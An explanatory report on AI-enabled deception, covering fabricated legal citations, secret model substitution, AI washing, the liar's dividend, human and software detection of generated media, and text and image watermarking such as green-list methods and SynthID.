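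Describing an AI output truthfully doesn't always remove the harm, because the output itself can cause part of it. PsyPost describes an experiment in which deepfakes of politicians damaged viewers' opinions of them even when the viewers realised the videos were fake. The damage occurred mostly among viewers who had liked the politician, and it did not extend to their broader political beliefs. A fabricated sexual image can also humiliate the person it shows even if everyone knows a machine made it.

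A false identity can also be too obvious to deceive anyone. *CivicBench* (2026), a study of how to detect generated political video, cites a press report about an Indonesian election video that "resurrected" the dictator Suharto. He had died in 2008, so viewers had good reason to know that he hadn't recorded it. A campaign that uses such a video is borrowing his appeal, which doesn't require viewers to believe that he is speaking.

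### Unchecked text presented as verified work

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, November 2026). Most involve people representing themselves.

That count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so the database misses fakes that nobody noticed. In June it held 1,600 examples from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*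 (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Some of this growth must reflect wider use of AI and judges who now know what to look for.

UK figures vary with the counting method. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases with AI problems in judgments from England and Wales in 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 cases by October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

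An invented citation starts as the model's error, but a lawyer who files it in a brief makes a false claim of her own by telling the court that the case is genuine law. If she looks the case up first and can't find it, she loses only a few minutes. In an Arizona case that Cronkite News (2025) covered, a brief cited three cases that did not exist, each with a case number and the initials of a real judge. The Arizona judge found that 12 of the brief's 19 citations were fabricated, misleading or unsupported. An invented opinion may also harm the reputation of the judge it names.

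A better model would prevent some of these cases, so the harm depends partly on a fault in the system. But even if all 19 citations had been correct, the lawyer would still have misrepresented unchecked text as careful research, though probably nobody would have found out.

Output from specialist tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems produced false material 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. If a lawyer builds a brief on six answers from such a system and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.83⁶, or about 67%, even at the lower rate. Newer systems may do better, but the error rate would have to fall below 1% to bring that chance under about 6%.

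Most of these filings look careless rather than dishonest. Some people may hardly realise that they are using AI. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a British prosecutor who cited an invented case, apparently from an AI answer in an internet search. She misrepresented the case to the High Court, but this was not misuse, because she had not set out to use AI to cause harm. Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory.

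Carelessness is a weaker excuse once someone has pointed out the error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He may have been lazy rather than deceitful, but he could no longer say he had trusted the AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

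A text can be misrepresented even if every fact in it is accurate. In an English assault case, an investigating police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would secure the highest sentence and make the judge weep. Checking the facts would not have solved the problem, because courts read such statements as the victim's own account of the harm, and the officer had used software to put her grief into words. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

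### One company's model served as another's

An AI company can forward a customer's question to any model it has access to, including a competitor's. The customer sees only the returned text, under the company's own product name. Anthropic alleges that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, have substituted models in this way. Anthropic competes with both, and an outsider would probably need the two developers' server records to confirm or refute the allegation.

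This differs from distillation, which at least produces a new model. A company that substitutes passes on the competitor's answers themselves.

A seller can benefit from secretly substituting either a weaker or a stronger AI model for the one it advertises. Suppose a reseller charges $10 per million words for a leading model but uses one that costs $1. It keeps the other $9, and its customers get worse answers. A new developer might instead pass off another company's stronger model as its own, losing money on every answer to look more capable to customers and investors. Independent testers would then credit the developer with the other company's abilities and safeguards. Customers' confidential questions might also go to a company they never agreed to deal with.

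Routing a question to another model is harmless if the customer knows about it. Anthropic notifies users when it falls back from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Without that notice, Anthropic would be misrepresenting the weaker model's answer as Fable 5's.

Asking a model for its name is a poor way to check whether it is the one advertised. An operator can instruct it to give any name, and a distilled model may repeat the name of the model it learned from. A more informative test is to ask it and the advertised model the same set of questions and compare their answers, but a seller who recognises the test can send those questions to the advertised model.

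### Exaggerated AI abilities

Companies also misrepresent whole products with false claims about AI, a practice often called "AI washing". In March 2024 the SEC settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. The firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting the findings.

In one case, a company allegedly credited AI with work that people did. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million by telling them that AI completed customers' purchases automatically. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand. Customers would still have received what they ordered, so the app may have seemed to work well. The alleged victims were the investors, who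 thought they were funding technology that would let the company grow without hiring more people.

Companies can also exaggerate what an AI product can do because they haven't tested it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Like the lawyer who files unchecked citations, DoNotPay vouched for reliability it had no basis for claiming, but an untested product can mislead thousands of customers at once.

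### Real evidence dismissed as fake

The opposite deception is to call a genuine recording AI-generated. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this can bring. The lie can work without an AI system producing anything, so developers can't prevent it by refusing requests or closing accounts.

In September 2025 President Trump said that a video showing items thrown from the White House was AI-generated, after his team had indicated that it was real, according to an Associated Press report that *CivicBench* cites. Such claims do not always convince people. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a 2026 study of cases from Sudan, examines a politician's tweet that dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated, arguing that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Most of the commenters whose replies the researchers analysed rejected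 the claim because they thought AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes and local slang, a reason that becomes less reliable as the technology improves.

A denial is more credible when people think fakes are common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this to calculate the size of the liar's dividend, which it treats as a problem of inference. Suppose people believe that 10 of every 100 damaging recordings are fake and have no other way to judge a particular one. They should give a politician's denial a 10% chance of being true. If they come to believe that half are fake, that chance should rise to 50%, even if the real number of fakes has not changed.

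Schiff and colleagues tested whether voters respond this way in five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing, and then saw an invented response. In some versions the politician said that misinformation was everywhere and nobody could know what was true, and in others the politician blamed opponents for a smear. Participants then rated their support for the politician.

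| Evidence | Response compared | Effect of calling the evidence fake |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | Silence | Support 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations higher |
| Written report | Apology | Support 0.10 standard deviations higher |
| Written report | Plain denial | Support 0.06 standard deviations higher, which could be chance |
| Video | Silence | No clear gain in three of four tests, 0.14 standard deviations in the fourth |
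| Video (Grohmann and colleagues) | Apology | Leadership rating 1.1 to 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale |

In the first experiment, a single statement against written reports had a substantial effect, reducing the share of participants who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party softened somewhat. Fact-checking may remove the benefit, as it did in a further experiment by the same team.

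These results are weaker evidence about AI than they first appear. Politicians could call a written story fake news long before deepfakes existed, and mentioning misinformation had no clear benefit over a plain denial. The tactic mostly failed in the video experiments, which come closest to testing the liar's dividend as Chesney and Citron described it. The exception came just after the 2022 US elections, when politicians blamed their opponents, so party loyalty may explain it better than doubts about video.

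A later experiment seems to contradict this. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed a German-language sample of 182 people genuine footage of a US state politician slurring a speech. They asked participants to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants who then read that the video was a deepfake rated the politician a much better leader than those who read an apology did.

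The comparison with an apology probably explains much of the difference. A politician who apologises confirms the scandal, which would lower anyone's leadership rating. The researchers estimated that participants' belief that the video was manipulated accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22-point effect, or about a sixth. Without a group that saw no response, the experiment can't show whether lying improved the politician's standing or the apology damaged it. It does show that a false claim can make people doubt real footage, since participants who read the claim were more inclined to call the video manipulated.

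With one exception, neither study found that a false claim of fakery reduced general trust in the media more than silence or an apology did. In one of the American experiments, trust was lower after the claim than after an apology. Both studies are also old for this subject. Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, and convincing generated video has since become much easier to make. That should make denials more plausible, but measuring by how much would require an experiment with today's viewers.

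In court, claiming that a recording is fake can help a defendant even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a 2026 paper on the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who sees a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says someone cloned his voice. The prosecution may then have to find expert witnesses and trace the file's history, which takes time and money.

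Digital signatures that prove where a recording came from would help, but they could make genuine recordings without a signature easier to dismiss as fake. Suppose 90 of 100 recordings are genuine and 80 of those carry a signature that forgers can't copy. Nobody can plausibly deny those 80, but the other 20 are ten genuine recordings and ten fakes. An unsigned recording now has a 50% chance of being fake, up from 10% before signatures, even though the number of fakes hasn't changed. A genuine video that a bystander filmed on an old phone would probably be unsigned.

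## How well people and software recognise generated material

Someone who receives an unsigned video from a bystander can judge it by eye or run it through detection software, but neither method is reliable for the best generated video. People do only a little better than guessing with most kinds of material, and software that scores well on familiar test sets often fails on material from new generators. The main exception is text, where the leading detectors have become quite accurate when nobody has tried to disguise the output.

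### What people can tell

In a typical experiment, participants see or hear a mix of real and generated items and label each one. Half the items are usually real, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, puts average accuracy at 55.5%, with an uncertainty range of 49% to 62%, so people may have done no better than guessing. Accuracy was highest for speech (62%) and lowest for text (52%), but the speech figure is based on eight results and could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 83%.

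That average covers older fakes, since the search for papers ended in October 2024, and it combines tasks with very different results. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people's voices with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. Listeners who had to say whether a single clip was real did better than chance. In a separate test, other listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. The median listener judged a clone and its original to be the same person in 83% of pairs, but made that mistake with two similar-sounding real people in only 11%. The second test is closer to the situation of an accounts clerk who takes a call apparently from her employer, because she is judging who is speaking, not whether the voice is human.

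*VIPBench* (2026) repeated the identity question with 1,290 listeners, who heard a clone as its source speaker 59% of the time. The same listeners also took two different real speakers for one person 26% of the time, so the comparisons were probably harder, and the 59% figure doesn't show that clones have become less convincing. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, average accuracy was below chance. Listeners relied on pauses, hesitations and emotion, all of which speech software can now imitate.

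People may also be growing too suspicious. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online listening game much like one from 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, at 71.2% against 72.9% in the earlier game, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They interpret this as growing distrust of real recordings, though some of the fall may be due to the two games using different genuine clips. The stable figure for fakes is also slightly misleading, because players caught only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are the easiest for a swindler to buy.

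Newer generators don't always make more convincing faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found that untrained people had the most trouble recognising generated faces from StyleGAN2, a 2020 generator. They had much less trouble with GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose faces often looked too perfect. The researchers did not retouch the images, but a scammer could generate many faces and choose the most ordinary one for a profile picture.

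The choice of generator matters just as much with video. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed people silent everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney alongside real footage, and participants labelled 62.5% of the clips correctly. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found 60% accuracy among 87 people. Xue and colleagues report that this fell to 43% for clips made from a text description alone. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used generated clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, each starting from a frame of real footage. Reviewers recognised 75.8% of the clips from the least convincing generator and 40.7% of those from the most convincing, Seedance 2.0. For 633 of the generated clips, all five reviewers who saw the clip accepted it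 as real.

Most people can't recognise generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which readers of personal profiles were right 50% to 52% of the time. It also cites a study in which people who write with language models every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, so familiarity seems to help.

People can ask questions in a live conversation, but few ask useful ones. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted by text with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy, slangy young internet user, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with 36% without that persona. Most participants made small talk, while the few who said something bizarre or tried a jailbreak were right most often. In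 a Finnish version, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected local language and culture to give the machine away, but judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

Speech was harder to fake in live conversation, at least with the systems tested in *Human or Machine?* (2026). Judges thought the best system was human in 37.8% of its English conversations, compared with 86.7% for real speakers. A fraudster can avoid this problem by playing a prepared recording.

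| Study | People | Task | Result of guessing | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diel and colleagues | 86,155 | Various, across 56 papers | 50% | 55.5% correct |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Is this voice real or a clone? | 50% | 60.8% correct on clones, 67.4% on real voices |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Is this speech real or fake? | 50% | 71.2% correct on fakes, 64.1% on real speech |
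| Guo and colleagues | 524 | Is this face real? | 50% | About 57% correct with StyleGAN2, 75% to 82% with GPT-5 |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Is this everyday video real? | 50% | 62.5% correct |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | Is this crisis video real, generated or uncertain? | The same share of "generated" answers for both kinds | "Generated" for 60.3% of generated clips and 22.8% of real ones |
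| *Is This Book AI-Generated?* | 4,600 | Did a person write this profile? | 50% | 50% to 52% correct |
| Jones and Bergen | 284 | Which chat partner is the person? | 50% | 27% correct against GPT-4.5 with a persona |

### Training, warnings and confidence

Training can help, but it works best when people know which generator made the images, and outside an experiment they usually don't. Diel and colleagues found average accuracy of about 65% in studies that gave people feedback, software support or images with exaggerated flaws. Guo and colleagues compared a short lesson on one generator's typical mistakes with a longer lesson covering five generators. For single GPT-5 faces, the specific lesson raised accuracy from 82.0% to 93.9%, while the general one left it at about 75%. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general lesson lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2%, largely because participants began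 to reject real photographs. The benefits of training lasted at least five months among the 342 people who came back.

Training has worked less well for voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a brief course changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but didn't make their answers more accurate. Players' accuracy in Müller and Choong's game rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, though this may be because weaker players stopped sooner.

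Warning people about deepfakes or paying them for accuracy has done little to improve detection. In a video experiment by Köbis and colleagues, one group read about the harm deepfakes can cause and another could earn money for correct answers. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) reports that participants still did only slightly better than chance, and *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) gives their overall accuracy as 57.6%.

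Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of Xue and colleagues' participants got 45% of the videos right but felt 62% sure of their answers on average, while the most accurate quarter got 82% right and felt only 67% sure. An editor would therefore gain very little by trusting whichever colleague sounds more certain. Overconfident participants were also more willing to share videos they took to be real, although this association doesn't establish that overconfidence was the cause.

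### How detection software works

Developers of detection software train a classifier on many items labelled as genuine or generated. The classifier learns statistical traces that generators leave behind. In images, these can be odd patterns in fine detail or faint seams where a new face meets the original picture. Some text detectors measure "perplexity", which is how unlikely each word is, given the words before it, according to a language model. Generated text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly produce likely words. These traces are by-products of generation, unlike watermarks, which developers insert on purpose.

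The software gives each new item a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which an item counts as generated. Suppose a newspaper tests a detector on 100 genuine and 100 generated photographs. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 90 of the generated photographs and 12 of the genuine ones. At 0.9, it flags 60 of the generated photographs and one of the genuine ones. The higher threshold avoids 11 false accusations but misses 30 more generated photographs. A claim that a detector is "90% accurate" therefore means little without the threshold and both error rates.

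*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) shows how much a detector's error rate can depend on which labels are counted. The researchers ran GPTZero, a commercial text detector, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so every flag had to be a mistake. GPTZero made very few mistakes when the researchers counted only its "AI" label. Its false-positive rate rose about tenfold when they also included "mixed" and low-confidence labels.

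Researchers often compare detectors by AUC (area under the curve), which does not require a fixed threshold. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated item higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A detector that separates the two perfectly has an AUC of 100%, and one that guesses has an AUC of 50%.

### From the laboratory to the internet

A detector can learn the traces of the generators in its training set and miss those of a new one. In 2025, researchers tested open-source detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of real and fake media that circulated online in 2024. The detectors' AUC was 45% to 50% lower than on earlier test sets.

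Liang and colleagues found the same weakness with newer video. They ran seven established detectors, with published AUC scores between 67.6% and 98.6%, on their crisis clips. Their average AUC was between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the generator. When the researchers set the threshold so that 5% of real videos were flagged, the detectors caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the generated ones, compared with 5% for random flagging. Among the models that the researchers only asked for a verdict, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, did best, with an average accuracy of about 63% on real and generated clips.

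One specialised detector, Skyra, seemed better, but its accuracy depended partly on the clips' timestamps. It caught 33.8% of one generator's clips when their length varied, but 96.4% when they all lasted about five seconds. Skyra receives the time of each frame along with the picture. When the researchers replaced those times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its average accuracy across all nine generators fell from 68.5% to 54.4%. In a related training collection, a final timestamp of exactly five seconds was correlated with the "real or generated" label, so Skyra had probably learned to use timestamps to classify clips.

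Sharing a video makes detection harder still, because platforms compress and shrink it. Liang and colleagues imitated this by re-encoding clips, halving their resolution, reducing the frame rate and adding a fake news badge. These changes cut the share of generated clips that the specialised models detected from 46.0% to 1.4%. Adding only the badge to re-encoded clips cut the share from 29.9% to 14.0%, even though a badge is no evidence of where the footage came from.

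These tests didn't include commercial detection services, which may do better, and clips that begin with a real frame are a particularly hard case. Results for speech look far stronger. Müller and Choong's detector got 94.5% right in their game, more than 20 percentage points above the human players. But most of the fakes came from published research collections, and Müller and Choong had trained the detector partly on public data, so its accuracy on a compressed phone call using speech from an unfamiliar generator could be much lower. One of the two also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.

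### Text detectors

Text detectors earned a bad reputation in 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on English essays by non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, reports that the detectors labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one detector flagged nearly 98% of the non-native speakers' essays. The likely reason is that the detectors treated low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary also choose more predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

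Leading detectors now make far fewer mistakes on ordinary text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on 200 human texts, and neither flagged any as AI-generated. Both also caught every text generated for the study with recent models. However, zero errors in 200 texts is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%, and the human texts came from a public collection that the companies may have used in training. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading general-purpose models can now identify AI text about as well as Pangram, given only a simple prompt. These results are much better than those for video. Rescorla's warning that much malicious generated content "cannot be reliably detected at all" seems too strong for undisguised text.

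The evidence on non-native writers is less reassuring. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words, but Turnitin was reporting on its own product. The same paper reports anecdotal evidence that both people and software mistake autistic writing for AI. A detector can have a low average error rate and still be wrong much more often about a small group of writers.

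Text that a person and a model wrote together is harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged the originals, but after light editing by AI, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures after light editing were 80% and 49%. Whether these flags are errors depends on what a flag is taken to mean, since AI edited the text but a scientist did the research and wrote the original. When software rewrote the AI text to sound more human, the detectors caught less than 4% of it.

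Researchers can't easily measure false positives on present-day writing because they no longer know which texts are free of AI. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the recent abstracts before any editing. Some of the abstracts were presumably written with AI, but the flags alone aren't enough to determine how many.

### What a false accusation costs

Whether a detector is good enough depends on what someone does with the result. Let p be the probability that an item is generated, F the cost of wrongly treating a genuine item as generated, and M the cost of missing a generated one. Acting on suspicion is worthwhile only if

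p > F / (F + M).

The probability p differs from the detector's score because it also depends on how common generated items are. Most flags from a provider's misuse classifier are false for the same reason. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the required certainty can vary.

| Decision | Invented costs | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher opens a misconduct case | A false accusation is 20 times as bad as a miss | 95% |
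| A newsroom delays a clip for an hour | A miss is ten times as bad as a needless delay | 9% |
| A newsroom tells its readers that a clip is fake | A false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss | 91% |
| A court rejects a recording that the prosecution relies on | Accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting real evidence | 9% |
| A court rejects a recording that supports an alibi | Rejecting real evidence is ten times as bad as accepting a fake | 91% |

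Teachers judging by their own impression are well below 95% accurate. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) summarises a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. At that rate, they would wrongly suspect 36 of every 100 honest essays. A good detector is much better evidence, but even a small error rate adds up over many essays. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of honest essays, a student who submits 40 over a degree has an 18% chance of at least one false accusation, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student with a plain, predictable style may get several flags, and a teacher could mistake the repetition for confirmation. A flag is also hard for the student to answer, because an AI detector gives only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied source. A flag is a reasonable ground for asking to see drafts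 or talking through the essay, but a poor one for a penalty, particularly if the university allows AI for correcting grammar.

Even a weak detector or an editor's unease can justify a call to the person who filmed a clip, because a mistaken suspicion at that stage only wastes time. Publishing a claim that the clip is fake is much riskier. Liang and colleagues' reviewers judged 22.8% of real crisis footage to be generated, and an editor who makes that mistake in public gives the people in the footage a way to deny what it shows. Running a second detector may not settle the matter. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero disagreed about 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles, and in 108 of those Pangram found AI and GPTZero didn't.

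The same doubt about a recording can lead a court to opposite decisions, depending on which side relies on the recording. Experts therefore have good reason to report error rates and leave the conclusion to the judge or jury. Those rates have to come from similar material, since an error rate for clean studio speech is a poor guide to accuracy on a voicemail forwarded three times. Jurors can't safely rely on their own ears either, because Müller and Choong's players called more than a third of genuine recordings fake.

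### What a correct detection leaves open

Even a perfect detector would show only that software had generated the material, and any false claim about the material is usually made outside the file. Xue and colleagues point out that people may knowingly share generated videos for entertainment or discussion. Such a video deceives nobody if its viewers know it is generated, but a detector would give it the same score as an identical copy posted as news.

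A detector can also classify a text correctly and still miss the deception, as it would with the column by the invented journalist Ervin B. Hoskins or the genuine research that the Russian-run centre published.

A detector could help the archive establish that the recording of an old man remembering a village dance was AI-generated. The archive would still have to read the letter that came with the recording to find out whether the donor had deceived anyone.

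## Watermarks, signed origin records and labels

Detection software has to infer a file's origin from traces that generators leave by accident. Identifying the origin is easier if the company that runs a generator marks its output, or if a photographer attaches proof that a picture came from a camera. A watermark is a statistical signal hidden in the content itself. A signed origin record is extra data attached to the file, with a cryptographic signature that reveals later changes. A visible label, such as "AI-generated", is a notice shown beside the content.

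These marks mainly help against misrepresentation. If the invented recording of a village dance had carried a watermark, the archive could have learned that software made it, whatever the donor claimed.

### A hidden signal in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one partly at random. Several tokens usually fit, and a text watermark biases the choice among them towards a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key.

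*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the green-list method. Suppose an unfinished sentence ends in "the old". The software combines the last word, "old", with a key to produce a number, then uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, with a fraction g of the tokens on the green list. The lists change at every step because they depend on the previous word.

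In the strict version, the model can pick only green tokens. This spoils some sentences, because the word after "Barack" should nearly always be "Obama", which may be red. A softer version adds a bonus to the score of every green token. The bonus in the paper's main example multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If the two were equally likely before, the green one now has an 88% chance. If the red one had a 99% chance, it still has 93%, so "Obama" normally stays.

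Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A person writing without the key would use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (green count − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

T is the number of tokens. The top of the fraction is the excess over the expected count, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance. For a text of 200 words, with each word treated as one token and g = 0.5, the expected count is 100 green words and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07. If the text has 140 green words, z = 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. A person without the key would produce that many green words less than once in 100 million texts.

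Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which should falsely flag about three human texts in 100,000. A 200-word text needs at least 129 green words to reach it. In a test on about 500 generated passages of that length, the detector caught 98.4%. Most misses were predictable passages, such as memorised text, where the model had little choice of words. Short texts are also hard to detect. If 70% of the words are green, z does not reach 4 until the text is 100 words long.

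The false-positive rate of three in 100,000 assumes that each word is independent evidence. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article about Barack Obama gains an extra green word at every mention. Counting each repeated phrase only once fixes most of the problem caused by repetition. Even so, *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-test produces more false positives in practice than the formula implies, so an operator should also measure the error rate on real human writing.

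OpenAI reports more modest performance for its commercial text watermark, which it announced in October 2026 to comply with European Union rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls the technology early and significantly limited. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but 17% once a quarter of the words have changed.

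The green-list arithmetic helps explain such a steep drop, although OpenAI's method may differ. Each list depends on the previous word, so changing one word also disturbs the evidence from the next. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only about 56% of neighbouring pairs remain intact (0.75 × 0.75). In the worked example, the excess of 40 green words would shrink to about 22, and z would fall from 5.7 to about 3.2, below the threshold. A longer text would be more likely to stay above the threshold because it contains more evidence.

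On undisguised text, OpenAI's watermark detector seems to perform worse than ordinary detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero, but a writer's style affects its results much less. A non-native speaker's plain vocabulary can look machine-written to an ordinary detector, but it doesn't make her more likely to use the words the watermark favors. A university worried about false accusations may value this more than catching a few extra essays.

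### Google's tournament method

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for text, images, video and audio. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the text version. The text watermark draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once, and runs a knockout tournament between them to choose one.

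With three rounds, there are eight candidate words. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each word in each round. The software pairs the candidates at random, and the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. It then pairs the four winners for a second round with new scores, and the winner of the third round becomes the next word. The researchers mostly used 30 rounds, which requires a mathematical shortcut because drawing the candidates one by one would mean drawing over a billion.

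When two different words meet, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so its chance of scoring 1 is 75% instead of 50%. The detector averages these scores over the whole text and checks whether the average is too high. If both candidates are the same word, the match adds no evidence, so SynthID, like the green list, fails on predictable text. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, so text watermarks may become weaker as models improve.

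The tournament preserves text quality better than the green list. With two competitors per match, each word is on average as likely as it would have been without the watermark. To test whether users noticed any difference, Google sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal share to an ordinary one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both within the range expected by chance. Google then began watermarking Gemini's text.

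That experiment is good evidence that a company can watermark text without annoying its customers. It did not measure detection, which the researchers tested on smaller public models.

### Images and audio

An image has millions of pixels that software can alter slightly without anyone noticing, so it has much more room for a watermark than a 200-word text. SynthID uses one neural network to add a pattern to the pixels and another to look for it. It adds the pattern after the generator has finished, so it works with any company's generator.

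*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) tested the version of the SynthID watermark that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photographs, using 30 kinds of everyday change to the image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks on average. When each change was applied at its strongest, it found 99.72%, and the next best method found 83.37%. SynthID's detection rate was lowest, at 98.06%, when several changes were combined.

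These are Google's results for its own product, and they don't cover attempts to remove the mark. They are still far better than the results for ordinary video detectors, which missed nearly all the generated clips after Liang and colleagues altered them as a platform might. The media and the tests differ, but a signal added deliberately clearly has a better chance of surviving ordinary sharing than a trace left by accident.

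Use of Google's SynthID watermark has grown quickly. Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, and a year later it reported 180 billion images and videos (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. In October, Kohli announced a public website where anyone can check a file (*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026).

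The site recognises marks from only four companies: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean technology company (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Google warns users that the site is "not a general AI detector". TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reports that the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs is also adopting SynthID, but ElevenLabs was not on the site's October list.

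Finding a mark is therefore much stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose an editor thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or generated, and that 60% of convincing fakes carry a mark the site can find. If the site also flags 0.1% of genuine clips, finding a mark raises the probability that the clip is generated to over 99%. Finding no mark lowers it only from 50% to 29%. The 60% is an invented figure for illustration, and Rijo reports no accuracy figures for the website itself.

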